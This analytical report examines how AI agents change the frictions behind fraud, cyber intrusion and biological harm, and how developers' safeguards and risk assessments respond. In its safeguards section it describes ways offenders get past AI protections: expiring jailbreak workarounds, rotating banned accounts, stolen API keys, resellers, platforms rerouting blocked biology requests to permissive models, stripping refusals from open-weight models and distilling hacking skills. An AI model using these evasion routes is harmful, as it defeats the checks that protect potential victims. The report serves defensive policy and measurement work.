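The evidence for the shortage is indirect. Florêncio and Herley rely partly on the low prices of stolen credentials, which sellers offered for about 5% of the account balance or less. But these were asking prices, and the researchers knew of no published account of an observed sale. Many sellers cheat, so some credentials were probably cheap because they were worthless. The argument also covers only American consumers' bank accounts around 2010, and criminals now have other ways to move money, including cryptocurrency.

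Agents could also ease the shortage of mules, because recruiting them is largely persuasion. They may even make mules unnecessary for the first transfer. Banks make it hard to move money irreversibly with only a password, but customers can do so in person with identification and a signature. A fraudster who persuades the victim to pay therefore avoids much of the problem. Romance-baiting works this way, though the scam compounds still employ money launderers. Extortion also relies on the victim paying. Anthropic reports that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates put stolen data on a public website to pressure a technology company into paying.

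Businesses that sell illegal goods face a similar obstacle because they need a bank to process card payments. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied 40 operations that sold products such as counterfeit medicines and software, largely through spam. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in more than 95% of spam. A seller could replace a suspended web address within minutes for a few dollars, but might need weeks to find a new bank.

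Losing a bank was also expensive. Banks that accepted such risky customers commonly held back 10% of each customer's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. With a 180-day hold, a business taking $1 million a month would have about $600,000 held after six months, and could lose all of it if the bank closed its account.

From 2010 onwards, brand owners complained to the card companies, which pressured the banks. McCoy and colleagues placed test orders over two years and recorded what happened after a seller stopped using a particular merchant account.

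| Next order after an account went out of use | No known complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 11% |
| Went through a different bank | 46% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

A complaint usually forced a seller to change banks, but in these figures it had little effect on whether the seller stopped selling altogether. Software was the exception. One manufacturer pursued every seller and each new account they opened, and soon a participant in a Russian-language forum reported that all the programmes selling counterfeit software had closed. Complaints about medicines were less thorough, and that market was larger and more profitable, so many sellers survived. Payment is therefore a strong barrier only if someone keeps closing the replacement accounts.

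The same approach can work against services that sell attacks. Park (2016) found in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* that interfering with payments to booters could restrict them and make it riskier for them to accept payments. An agent could complete the paperwork for a new merchant account, but it couldn't recover the money a bank had kept or make another bank accept the risk.

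### Delays and identity checks

Banks can deliberately make people wait for their money. In 2010, American rules required banks to release many kinds of deposit within two business days, but allowed a longer delay if the deposit exceeded $5,000, the account was less than 30 days old or the bank had reason to doubt the payment. A delay gives the victim and the bank time to discover a theft before the money leaves the mule's account. If the chance of discovery were 20% each day (an invented figure), 36% of thefts would be discovered during a two-day hold and 79% during a seven-day hold.

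An agent can't shorten a hold on a transfer, but it can manage transfers through many accounts at once so that the waits overlap. The hold then does little to limit the number of attempts, though it still lowers each attempt's chance of success.

Delays may also help when victims authorise the payment themselves, by giving them time to think or ask a relative. Florêncio and Herley found that urgency was a common theme in the stories told to mules, which suggests that fraudsters see time for reflection as a threat. A delay won't help much in a romance fraud if the victim has trusted the fraudster for months and still does during the wait.

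Holding every payment would inconvenience many honest customers. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, 999 honest payments wait for each fraudulent one. Suppose a bank can identify a group of payments that makes up 2% of the total but contains half the frauds. Out of 2,000 payments, it would hold 40, one of them fraudulent, so 39 honest payments would wait for each fraud it had a chance to stop. The bank would miss the other fraud, but delaying so few honest payments is much easier to justify.

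Identity checks work best when they require something an agent can't supply. A check that requires only plausible typed answers would barely slow an agent down. In 2011, a person generally had to visit a branch with government-issued identification to open an American bank account. Criminals could forge documents, but each account took effort, exposed someone to a camera and became useless once the bank froze it.

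Social media accounts have usually been much easier to obtain. In one experiment, researchers bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers for roughly $5,000, or about four cents each. They used the accounts to develop a way of detecting others, and Twitter then suspended accounts on a large scale. Immediately afterwards, 90% of newly purchased accounts were suspended by the time they arrived, so a working one cost about 40 cents. Two weeks later the share had fallen to 50%, and a working account cost about eight cents.

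Whether the price of an account deters a fraudster depends on how long the account lasts. Suppose an agent can hold a conversation for $0.50 and a verified account costs $5. If the account survives for 100 conversations, it adds $0.05 to the cost of each. If the platform closes it after two, it adds $2.50, raising the cost of each conversation from $0.50 to $3. Prices can also vary between countries, since many platforms verify users through local phone numbers. Making accounts expensive in one country achieves little if a fraudster can reach the same victims with cheaper accounts from another.

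### Laboratory work

Delays and identity checks exist because somebody chose to impose them. Laboratory work is difficult for other reasons, including the need for tacit knowledge, the "knowing how" that advice alone can't supply.

AI models were already strong on theory by early 2025. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Models also help beginners with biology tasks on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 biology novices did written questions, programming and similar work. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those without, although the models often did better on their own than when a novice was using them.

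The gain was much smaller in a real laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on work with viruses. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and the models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

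Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They devised this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

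AI did seem to help people make progress. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the stage, and the group succeeded at one basic task about six days sooner. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into success. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people with AI thought less of its help as the trial went on.

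A later analysis suggests that bad advice, as well as a lack of practical skill, held the AI group back. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one task that required choosing materials and a method before starting the practical work. The original trial had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked.

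| AI group on this task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials or method | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Among people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. If all 60 who requested materials had received a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. By this estimate, advice alone could roughly double success on this task, though more than half would still fail. The estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the correct plan may also have been better at practical work.

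According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions better. The 2025 trial therefore probably understates how much current models would help. It can't show by how much, because people who get past the planning stage may fail at the next one.

### Materials and waiting

Laboratory work is only one of several hard steps, so even a large gain in skill might not increase harm by the same factor. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, whereas an offender would have to obtain both without arousing suspicion. An agent can search catalogues, write to suppliers and fill in forms, but it can't hold a licence, show that a laboratory exists at the delivery address or make a suspicious supplier send the goods. Tests of agents in live phone apps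 don't show how well these controls work, because the researchers intercepted the final action.

Supplier checks on buyers are effective only to the extent that the supplier verifies what buyers say. If a supplier accepts whatever the buyer writes, an agent can supply a convincing story with almost no effort. Requiring a licence that the supplier confirms with the issuing authority would preserve much more of the effort an offender needs to make. Similarly, when an agent hires someone to do the physical work, asking who the customer is helps only if that person checks the answer.

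Some waits are beyond anybody's control, such as the time living cultures take to grow or parcels take to arrive. Suppose a project takes 20 weeks, including 12 weeks of unavoidable waiting. An agent that eliminated everything else would shorten it to 12 weeks, so someone working on one project at a time could finish at most 1.7 times as many (20 ÷ 12).

Someone who plans a single attack gains less from finishing eight weeks sooner than from being able to finish at all. A long wait may still prevent the attack by giving the person time to lose interest or attract attention, though an agent can keep track of the plan in the meantime.

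### Ranking the frictions

A friction is most worth protecting if it currently stops people, an agent can't do the work, many routes to the harm pass through it, and the nearest substitute is poor. A friction that fails even one of these tests can be weak. For instance, an agent can't make a culture grow faster, but the wait hardly matters if the offender would have failed at the practical work anyway.

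The table ranks the main frictions for each kind of harm from strongest to weakest. The rankings are judgements, because nobody has measured all of these steps in the same way.

| Harm | Friction | Does it bind now? | Can an agent do it? | Do many routes need it? | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber intrusion | 1. Turning access into money | Often, for thieves | Partly; it can sort data and negotiate | Yes, if the aim is profit | Fairly good: extortion makes the victim pay |
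| | 2. Approving and checking agents' work | In some large campaigns | Increasingly | Many | Good: accept more mistakes |
| | 3. Finding a way in | Less than before | Yes | Yes | Good: another poorly protected target |
| Fraud | 1. Moving the money | Yes, especially with stolen passwords | Partly; it can recruit people and fill in forms | Nearly all | Mixed: cryptocurrency, or a new bank after weeks |
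| | 2. Proving identity in person or on video | Sometimes | Partly; software can disguise a face | Some | Good where other platforms check less |
| | 3. Holding long conversations | Where people still do it | Yes | Many personal frauds | Good: cheap or forced labour |
| Biological harm | 1. Practical laboratory work | Yes, for novices | Mostly no; it can advise | Nearly all | Poor: a skilled accomplice, who may refuse or talk |
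| | 2. Obtaining controlled materials | Probably, but the trial didn't test it | Partly; it can order but not hold a licence | Many | Depends on how well other suppliers check |
| | 3. Planning and troubleshooting | Less than in 2025 | Largely | Nearly all | Fairly good: published information |
| | 4. Waiting | Rarely, for a single attempt | No | Nearly all | Poor |

Practical laboratory work ranks above controlled materials mainly because the evidence that it stops people is better. In the trial, most people failed even though they had the materials, so practical difficulties and bad advice were enough to stop them. Material controls may be just as strong a barrier, and they would become more important if better advice or laboratory robots made the practical work easier. They also affect trained biologists, for whom laboratory work is a much weaker barrier.

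Moving the money is the step that holds fraudsters back most, because nearly every fraud for profit needs it and agents can do only part of it. Conversation holds them back least. It accounts for most of the labour in a scam compound, but agents can replace that labour, so a safeguard that relied on fraudsters running out of time to talk would weaken quickly.

Having to approve agents' work is a similarly fragile barrier to cyber intrusion. It limited how many targets the 2025 espionage group could handle, but some attackers have since stopped approving individual steps. Intruders also used to have to rebuild their tools themselves whenever security software recognised the old ones. Anthropic found that the spies linked to the Russian state had agents do this automatically, so they had much less work to do after each new detection.

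Where intrusion ranks depends most on what the attacker wants. A thief has to turn access into money, while a spy needs only the information, and someone who wants to cause disruption can stop after breaking in. Florêncio and Herley made this point in 2011. They suggested that the shift from hacking for sport to hacking for money was good news, though many people found it alarming, because it pitted hackers against banks, which had centuries of experience with fraud. Agents that make break-ins easier therefore add the most harm where the attacker doesn't need to make money from them.

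## Model safeguards as effort barriers, and switching between models

An AI developer can make a crime harder at the start, when the offender tries to use the agent, while banks and laboratory suppliers do so at a later stage. In practice, the developer's safeguards add effort rather than rule out misuse, because persistent people sometimes get past them. The kind of effort depends on the safeguard.

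| Safeguard | How it works | Effort it adds for an offender |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Time and skill to get the help anyway |
| Classifiers | A separate program screens requests and answers and blocks some of them | Time, skill and attention for as long as the work lasts |
| Account bans | The company closes accounts that it links to misuse | Money and time for a new account, and interrupted work |
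| Identity checks | Users must show who they are | Another person's identity, or a greater risk of getting caught |
| Verified access | Only approved users can do certain kinds of work | The cooperation of an institution that will vouch for the user |

Verified access is meant for dual-use work, which both attackers and defenders do. On its most capable models, Anthropic automatically blocks plainly prohibited requests, such as help with large-scale data theft. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic handles riskier dual-use security work through a Cyber Verification Program, so that approved defenders can continue.

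Anthropic has reached a similar view about biology. Two researchers used Claude in projects on venoms and toxins that could have led to either painkillers or poisons. The classifier let most of this work through by design, because it targets known biological weapons and can't reliably detect a user's intent. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

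### Evidence that safeguards cost offenders something

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* reports that users of cybercrime forums had some early success in getting mainstream chatbots to ignore their restrictions, but that complaints about safeguards became widespread after late 2024. Workarounds became hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. The paper is sceptical of most claims about AI and cybercrime, but it treats this as compelling evidence that safeguards hinder beginners. But the complaints don't show how many people gave up, and anyone with a reliable workaround has good reason not to post about it.

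Prices may be a better measure of how well safeguards work, and Hughes, Collier and Thomas suggest tracking them. In 2023 one forum seller charged $1 for each AI-generated nude image of a real woman. That price is low, but the buyer also had to find a seller and trust them. In early 2026 the image generator in the chatbot Grok, which had very few restrictions on sexual content, let any user make such images without a seller.

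As of its September 2026 report, Anthropic had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable and best protected models. Safeguards may be the reason, but access was also limited. Going by the dates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Fable 5 was available for less than three of the nine months the report covers. The general public can't use Mythos. Hackers may also have found the other models good enough, or Anthropic may have failed to detect malicious activity on Fable or Mythos.

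In one case, safeguards led a company to switch models. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company also known as Z.ai, wanted to copy the hacking skills of leading American models by training its own on their answers. It tried Fable first but gave up because the safeguards degraded its attempts. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they thought these had weaker safeguards.

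Safeguards also pushed a researcher who was planning bird flu experiments towards weaker models. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its better models, so the researcher spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. It does not claim that the researcher intended harm.

### One-off and renewed costs

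A safeguard deters less when an offender can do more after getting past it. One that takes 20 hours to get past adds 20 hours to a single task, but only 12 minutes per task if an agent then carries out 100 tasks. A developer can keep the added time higher by making the offender get past the safeguard again, for instance by banning the account or closing the gap that let the offender through. The table shows the time added per task.

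| Tasks completed | 20 hours, paid once | Paid again every 50 tasks | Paid again every 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 10 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 100 | 12 minutes | 24 minutes | 2 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.2 minutes | 24 minutes | 2 hours |

Someone who gets only advice from a chatbot will seldom reach the bottom rows, but someone with an agent can reach them quickly. A one-off barrier that took 20 hours to get past would have added about a minute to each attack in the $50 campaign, which involved about 1,200 websites. In Clymer and colleagues' uplift model, the total time spent on evasion would level off after the first task if the barrier were one-off, but would keep rising if the developer renewed it.

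A safeguard that people only have to get past once can still stop some of them from starting. In the earlier entry example, where an agent cuts the work to 20 hours, a 20-hour safeguard would raise the total for a first attempt to 40 hours. The number of people who start would fall from 274 to 114 with the narrow spread of willingness, and from 382 to 274 with the wide one. One-off barriers mainly reduce how many people start, while renewed barriers also limit how often people repeat their attempts.

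This assumes that each offender has to do all the work. If one person finds a workaround and publishes it, everyone else can copy it with almost no effort, as happened with the videos about Hyundais and Kias. A workaround that stops working within a week does much less damage, because latecomers can't use it and the person who found it has to look for another.

Bans make misuse take effort again only if new accounts are hard to get. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved to a second set. A large company can afford thousands of spare accounts, but a beginner who loses their only account may give up.

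Offenders also keep whatever the agent made before the ban. Weapons engineers in Yemen used Claude to develop missile guidance software. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had apparently built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

Monitoring an agent while it works can stop a task before it is finished, but only if the harm is recognisable. On the Chinese studio's dating apps, each fraudulent conversation looked like ordinary role-play. To detect that kind of fraud, a company has to look at a customer's whole operation, which requires keeping some record of what the customer does.

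### Stolen access, resellers and other providers

Someone who runs into a strong safeguard can also look for another way to get access, or for another model. A common way to get access is to steal an API key, a code that lets software use an AI model on the key owner's account. A group of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under the victim's name.

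Stolen access lets a thief avoid bans and identity checks, but the same refusals and classifiers still apply to the thief's requests unless the account has special permissions. Giving verified users those permissions therefore gives thieves a reason to target them. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. The criminals who had earlier attacked hotel-booking sites tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed.

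Offenders can also buy access from unauthorised resellers. Many forum users look for cheap accounts, but they risk being cheated. One group advertised discounted access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model and stole their login details. Forum members complained more about fake resellers in 2026. Their distrust of one another makes buying access harder, even without any action by AI companies.

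Switching to a provider with weaker safeguards can be almost effortless. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for research that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. Anthropic banned the accounts behind it, but the operator was back within days and later changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. The scientists didn't have to do anything, and the research continued. Switching was easy because a close substitute was available, as it was for booter customers.

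Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies affected. If those companies strengthened their safeguards in response, a platform like this would have fewer services to send its requests to. Those safeguards would not help with models that offenders can run themselves.

### The open-weight gap

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer then can't monitor every user, ban anyone or withdraw the model. The model can still refuse requests, but people with the weights can often remove its refusals easily. Some models hardly refuse anyway. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in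 tests by the safety organisation SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

An offender who switches from a closed model to an open one mainly loses capability. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. One of the simulated attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

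Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, the best open-weight model was 6–7 months behind on cybersecurity. Barry identifies the model as Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Because the tests differ from AISI's, this doesn't show that the gap had widened since the summer.

The gap in general ability between open and closed models is smaller. The research group Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models become able to do tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. It also found that the length of tasks models can do was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would eventually catch up.

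By Raschka's measure, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, on 3 December. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a single figure can mislead. All these estimates leave out models that companies use privately.

Forum users found open-weight models slow, demanding to run and much less useful. That may be less true now, and money is no longer much of an obstacle. At the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost AISI's testers about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $1.19 but did not get as far.

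The capability gap between closed and open-weight models limits how much harm safeguards on closed models can prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a type of crime causes $10 million of damage a year without AI, $40 million if offenders use the best open-weight model, and $100 million if they use the best closed model without safeguards. Perfect safeguards on every closed model would prevent at most $60 million of this damage a year, because offenders could still use the open-weight model. Once an open-weight model caught up with today's best closed model, damage could rise to $100 million even with those safeguards in place.

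Safeguards on closed models therefore delay misuse, which AISI describes as giving defenders time to prepare. If defenders needed four months to fix the weaknesses that a new model could exploit, a six-month gap would be long enough, but a three-month gap would leave them exposed for a month. In practice, organisations fix weaknesses at very different speeds, so even a long gap would leave some exposed.

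For some crimes, the gap between closed and open-weight models hardly matters, because open-weight models are already good enough. The agent that won people's trust in the seven-day romance-baiting trial ran on models from early 2025, and the best open-weight models have since overtaken those in general ability. Strict refusals by closed models would probably do little to stop a fraudster willing to switch to an open-weight one. Refusals matter more for long, difficult intrusions, where a few months of model progress can determine whether the agent finishes.

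The gap also depends partly on safeguards. Shortly before it released GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of other companies' models. Anthropic warns that this kind of copying can pass on dangerous abilities without the safeguards. It is unclear how much the copying improved GLM-5.3, but weak safeguards at one company can help produce a model that offenders can use to avoid other companies' safeguards.

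### Whether restrictions mainly burden defenders

People who protect computer systems need much the same help as people who attack them, since both have to find weaknesses and work out which ones matter. If attackers can steal access or download a model while defenders follow the rules, restrictions could slow defenders more than attackers.

Attackers have capable alternatives to closed models. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the relevant security fixes. Restrictions on closed models would not have prevented these attacks, but they might have delayed someone trying to protect Firefox users.

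Defenders also have little time to spare. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the disclosure of many serious software flaws in October 2026 strained emergency response teams. Lambert's best guess is that more people and resources have since gone into fixing flaws. If so, each legitimate request that a safeguard blocks wastes unusually valuable time.

On the other hand, offenders go to a lot of trouble to use closed models. They steal keys, buy accounts from resellers who may cheat them, and look for workarounds that soon expire. Most of this effort would be pointless if open-weight models were just as useful. Some of it has another explanation, since a stolen key also provides free computing and hides the thief's identity. Much of the evidence predates the best open-weight models of late 2026. Still, the bird flu researcher's weeks with weak models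 and Zhipu's retreat from Fable show that restrictions can leave people with worse tools.

Verified access can shift more of the burden onto offenders, because a defender needs to get approved only once, while an offender who loses access may have to get approved repeatedly. Suppose approval takes ten hours of work. If a security company then completes 1,000 tasks, approval has added 36 seconds of work per task. If an offender gains approval by deception and loses it after ten tasks, approval has added an hour per task, 100 times as much.

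That advantage depends on honest users being able to qualify. A large security company can easily prove what it does, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have no employer to vouch for them, and could be left with the same open-weight models as the attackers. To find out whom the restrictions burden most, developers would need to count the legitimate tasks blocked, measure how long defenders wait for approval, and compare both with the time offenders lose.

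## How risk assessments should measure agent execution

Before releasing a model, AI developers assess what it could help people do, and they use the results to help decide how strong its safeguards need to be. The largest developers publish policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a model crosses one, the company is supposed to add protections or hold the model back. Some thresholds concern help the model gives a person, and others concern work it does itself.

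### What the companies' thresholds count

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types. It reaches the second if it can replace the experts needed to develop new types, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Two other thresholds cover the automation of research and AI systems that might sabotage human plans.

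OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of danger, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help. It is Critical if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to laboratory equipment, make a biological weapon without human intervention. In cybersecurity, both levels concern automation. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, and it can be Critical if it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a single high-level goal.

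Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its misuse thresholds mostly by the result. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This threshold applies whether the model advises the attacker or does the work itself.

| Company | Help to a person | Work the AI does itself |
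|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | Replacing rare experts on new weapons; automated research |
| OpenAI | Biology, High and part of Critical | Part of biology, Critical; cybersecurity, High and Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Manipulating people in conversation; cyberattacks, which can also count as help |

Execution is therefore already part of these policies, most clearly in OpenAI's rules on hacking. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level under those rules, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework later that month.

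Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's regular assessment, points out that hacking had no chapter or rating in the assessment, although it accounted for more of the changes since the previous one than any other topic.

None of the three policies has a threshold for ordinary fraud, mainly because they are meant for catastrophes. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A million thefts of $200 each would total $200 million, a thousandth of $200 billion. Companies can deal with fraud under their ordinary usage rules, and Anthropic says its usage policy covers concerns outside the scaling policy. But a harm without a threshold doesn't trigger the detailed assessment that these policies require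 for weapons.

Even when an assessment finds that a model saves labour, the company may give that finding little weight. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in which the uplift was mostly saved time. The company judged that this was not enough to add severe harm, because the answers lacked detail and novelty. Outside testers also found that the model could save time for technically trained users on chemical and biological tasks, but it gave less trained users little help and sometimes hindered them.

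That judgement may well have been right, since practical laboratory work stops most novices however quickly they finish their reading. The same judgement would be wrong for a crime where the barrier is the time it takes. The published assessment doesn't give the hours saved, so readers can't tell how close the model came to meaningfully increasing the risk.

### A test of advice

The fraud test that Mai and colleagues published in February 2026 shows what an assessment of information can miss. They divided each fraud into six stages, from planning to scaling up, and wrote a request and a follow-up for each stage. They fixed all twelve prompts in advance, so a model's answer never affected the next request. Another AI model graded every answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. One compared the information with what a web search would provide, and the other measured how ready the material was to use.

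Only 5.6% of answers reached the fourth level, "ready to use", or higher. Among models retrained to remove their safeguards, the share was 22.5%. Hardly any answers reached the fifth level, which required a tool that could carry out tasks under a person's supervision. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the limits of current models. But the test consisted of text exchanges, with no tools except web search on some models and no other people to contact, so a model that could run a fraud for weeks had little opportunity to show it.

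The grades also don't measure how much labour a model saves. Most of what workers in a scam compound produce is ordinary friendly messages, which a grader would have no reason to score highly. A model that wrote all of them could save the compound hundreds of working days a month and still score near the bottom on a test like this.

Mai and colleagues varied the imagined offender, from a person with few technical skills to an organised group, and found that this made little difference to the scores. That is plausible for information, which an individual and a group can both read. But an agent would save a group with 300 staff far more labour than it would save one person, because the group has more work to hand over.

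The test found that models give relatively little uplift in fraud "through information provision" unless the user makes a serious effort to get past the safeguards. This answers the question the test was designed for, but it shouldn't be read as a finding about fraud in general.

### Methods that come closer

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for cyberattack capabilities, by Rodriguez and colleagues, is designed to identify the stages that make an attack expensive. Google DeepMind's researchers used a similar analysis to assess Gemini 3 Pro. They studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's final goal. For each attack, one or two experts estimated what every phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. The researchers used these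 figures to estimate how far AI could reduce the cost of such an attack, and in which phases.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack costs $200,000, including $20,000 for research into the target and $120,000 for developing tools. Automating 90% of the research would save $18,000, or 9% of the total, while automating half of the development would save $60,000, or 30%. In this example, a test showing that a model can do half of the development would matter more than one showing that it can do most of the research.

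Cost is a better guide than a count of tasks, but the most expensive phase isn't necessarily the step that limits the attack. An attack may depend on the only insider who can open a door, even if the bribe is cheap. The sample also consists of famous, costly attacks, so it provides little evidence about the small online shops that became worth attacking once a break-in cost $50.

Google DeepMind tests how much a model reduces costs by giving it hacking challenges suited to an experienced professional. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had reached an early-warning level but not the threshold.

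An agent that scores zero for complete solutions could still save a lot of labour. If it did 90% of the work on every challenge and then got stuck, a skilled person working with it might finish ten times as many challenges as they could alone. An agent that got stuck at the beginning would also score zero, but it would save no labour. To distinguish these cases, testers would have to let a person help and record how much help the agent needed.

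The cyber risk models that Murray and colleagues built at SaferAI in 2025 go beyond the difficulty of an attack and estimate the harm expected in a year. They start with estimates of the number of offenders, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage without AI. Experts then judge how an AI model with particular scores on hacking tests would change each estimate. A computer simulation combines the experts' ranges into a range for the yearly harm and shows how much each factor contributed to the change.

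A developer could use the two methods together, since the stage analysis shows where an agent saves money and the risk model shows what those savings might lead to. Both methods rely on experts to guess how test scores translate into work saved, though much of that relationship can be measured.

### Five measures

Measuring five quantities would cover most of what assessments of AI advice leave out. The table shows how to get evidence on each from trials in which volunteers do harmless versions of the work, tests of agents, and records of real misuse.

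| Measure | Trial with volunteers | Test of an agent | Incident data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours and interventions per completed attempt | Time people with and without an agent | Count how often a tester has to step in | Count the user's instructions and approvals |
| Total cost of a completed attempt | Record time, spending and delays | Add up computing costs, including failed runs | Collect criminals' prices and bills |
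| Attempts one person can run at once | Add tasks until the results get worse | Compare the agent's working time with the help it needs | Count overlapping tasks by the same user |
| Binding step, before and after | Give some people one step already finished | Record where runs stop | Find where banned users' attempts stalled |
| Where offenders would otherwise go | Make one paid task easier and see which others people drop | Repeat the test with other models and ordinary software | Follow what offenders do after a ban |

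Risk assessments should count the hours spent on failed attempts as well as successful ones. Suppose 20 people each spend 30 hours on a task without an agent, and two finish. That is 600 hours in total, or 300 per completion. With an agent, 20 people each spend 10 hours and five finish, which is 40 hours per completion. Comparing only those who finished would show a threefold reduction in hours, but counting everyone shows a 7.5-fold reduction. Recording hours at every step also provides evidence from people who fail, which is useful when successes are as rare as in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

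Interventions need a separate count, because ten one-minute questions spread through the night tie a person down more than a single ten-minute review. They also determine how many attempts someone can run at once. If an agent works for *N* minutes between requests and each request takes a person *H* minutes, one person can keep about this many agents busy:

(*N* + *H*) / *H*

In the 2025 espionage campaign, agents spent one to four hours finding a weakness and getting in, and a person then spent two to ten minutes on review. The formula gives anything from 7 agents (one hour of work, ten minutes of review) to 121 (four hours, two minutes) for one person to supervise. The real number would be lower, because several agents would sometimes need help at the same moment. This wide range is a good reason to measure both times for each model rather than rely on a general impression that the agent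 is "mostly autonomous".

Risk assessments should measure more than the hours an agent saves, because it can also add bills, delays or a greater risk of getting caught. Testers can record the bills and delays fairly easily. They can't observe the risk of arrest in a laboratory, and would have to estimate it from police and company records.

To find which step is the main obstacle to completing a task, researchers can remove one difficulty at a time. They could give one group of volunteers a finished plan and another a finished piece of software, then compare how many in each group complete the whole task. The step whose removal raises completion most is currently the main obstacle. Repeating the experiment with an agent shows whether the main obstacle has changed. This is more informative than measuring how well the agent performs each step, because an agent can excel at a step that wasn't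 preventing people from completing the task.

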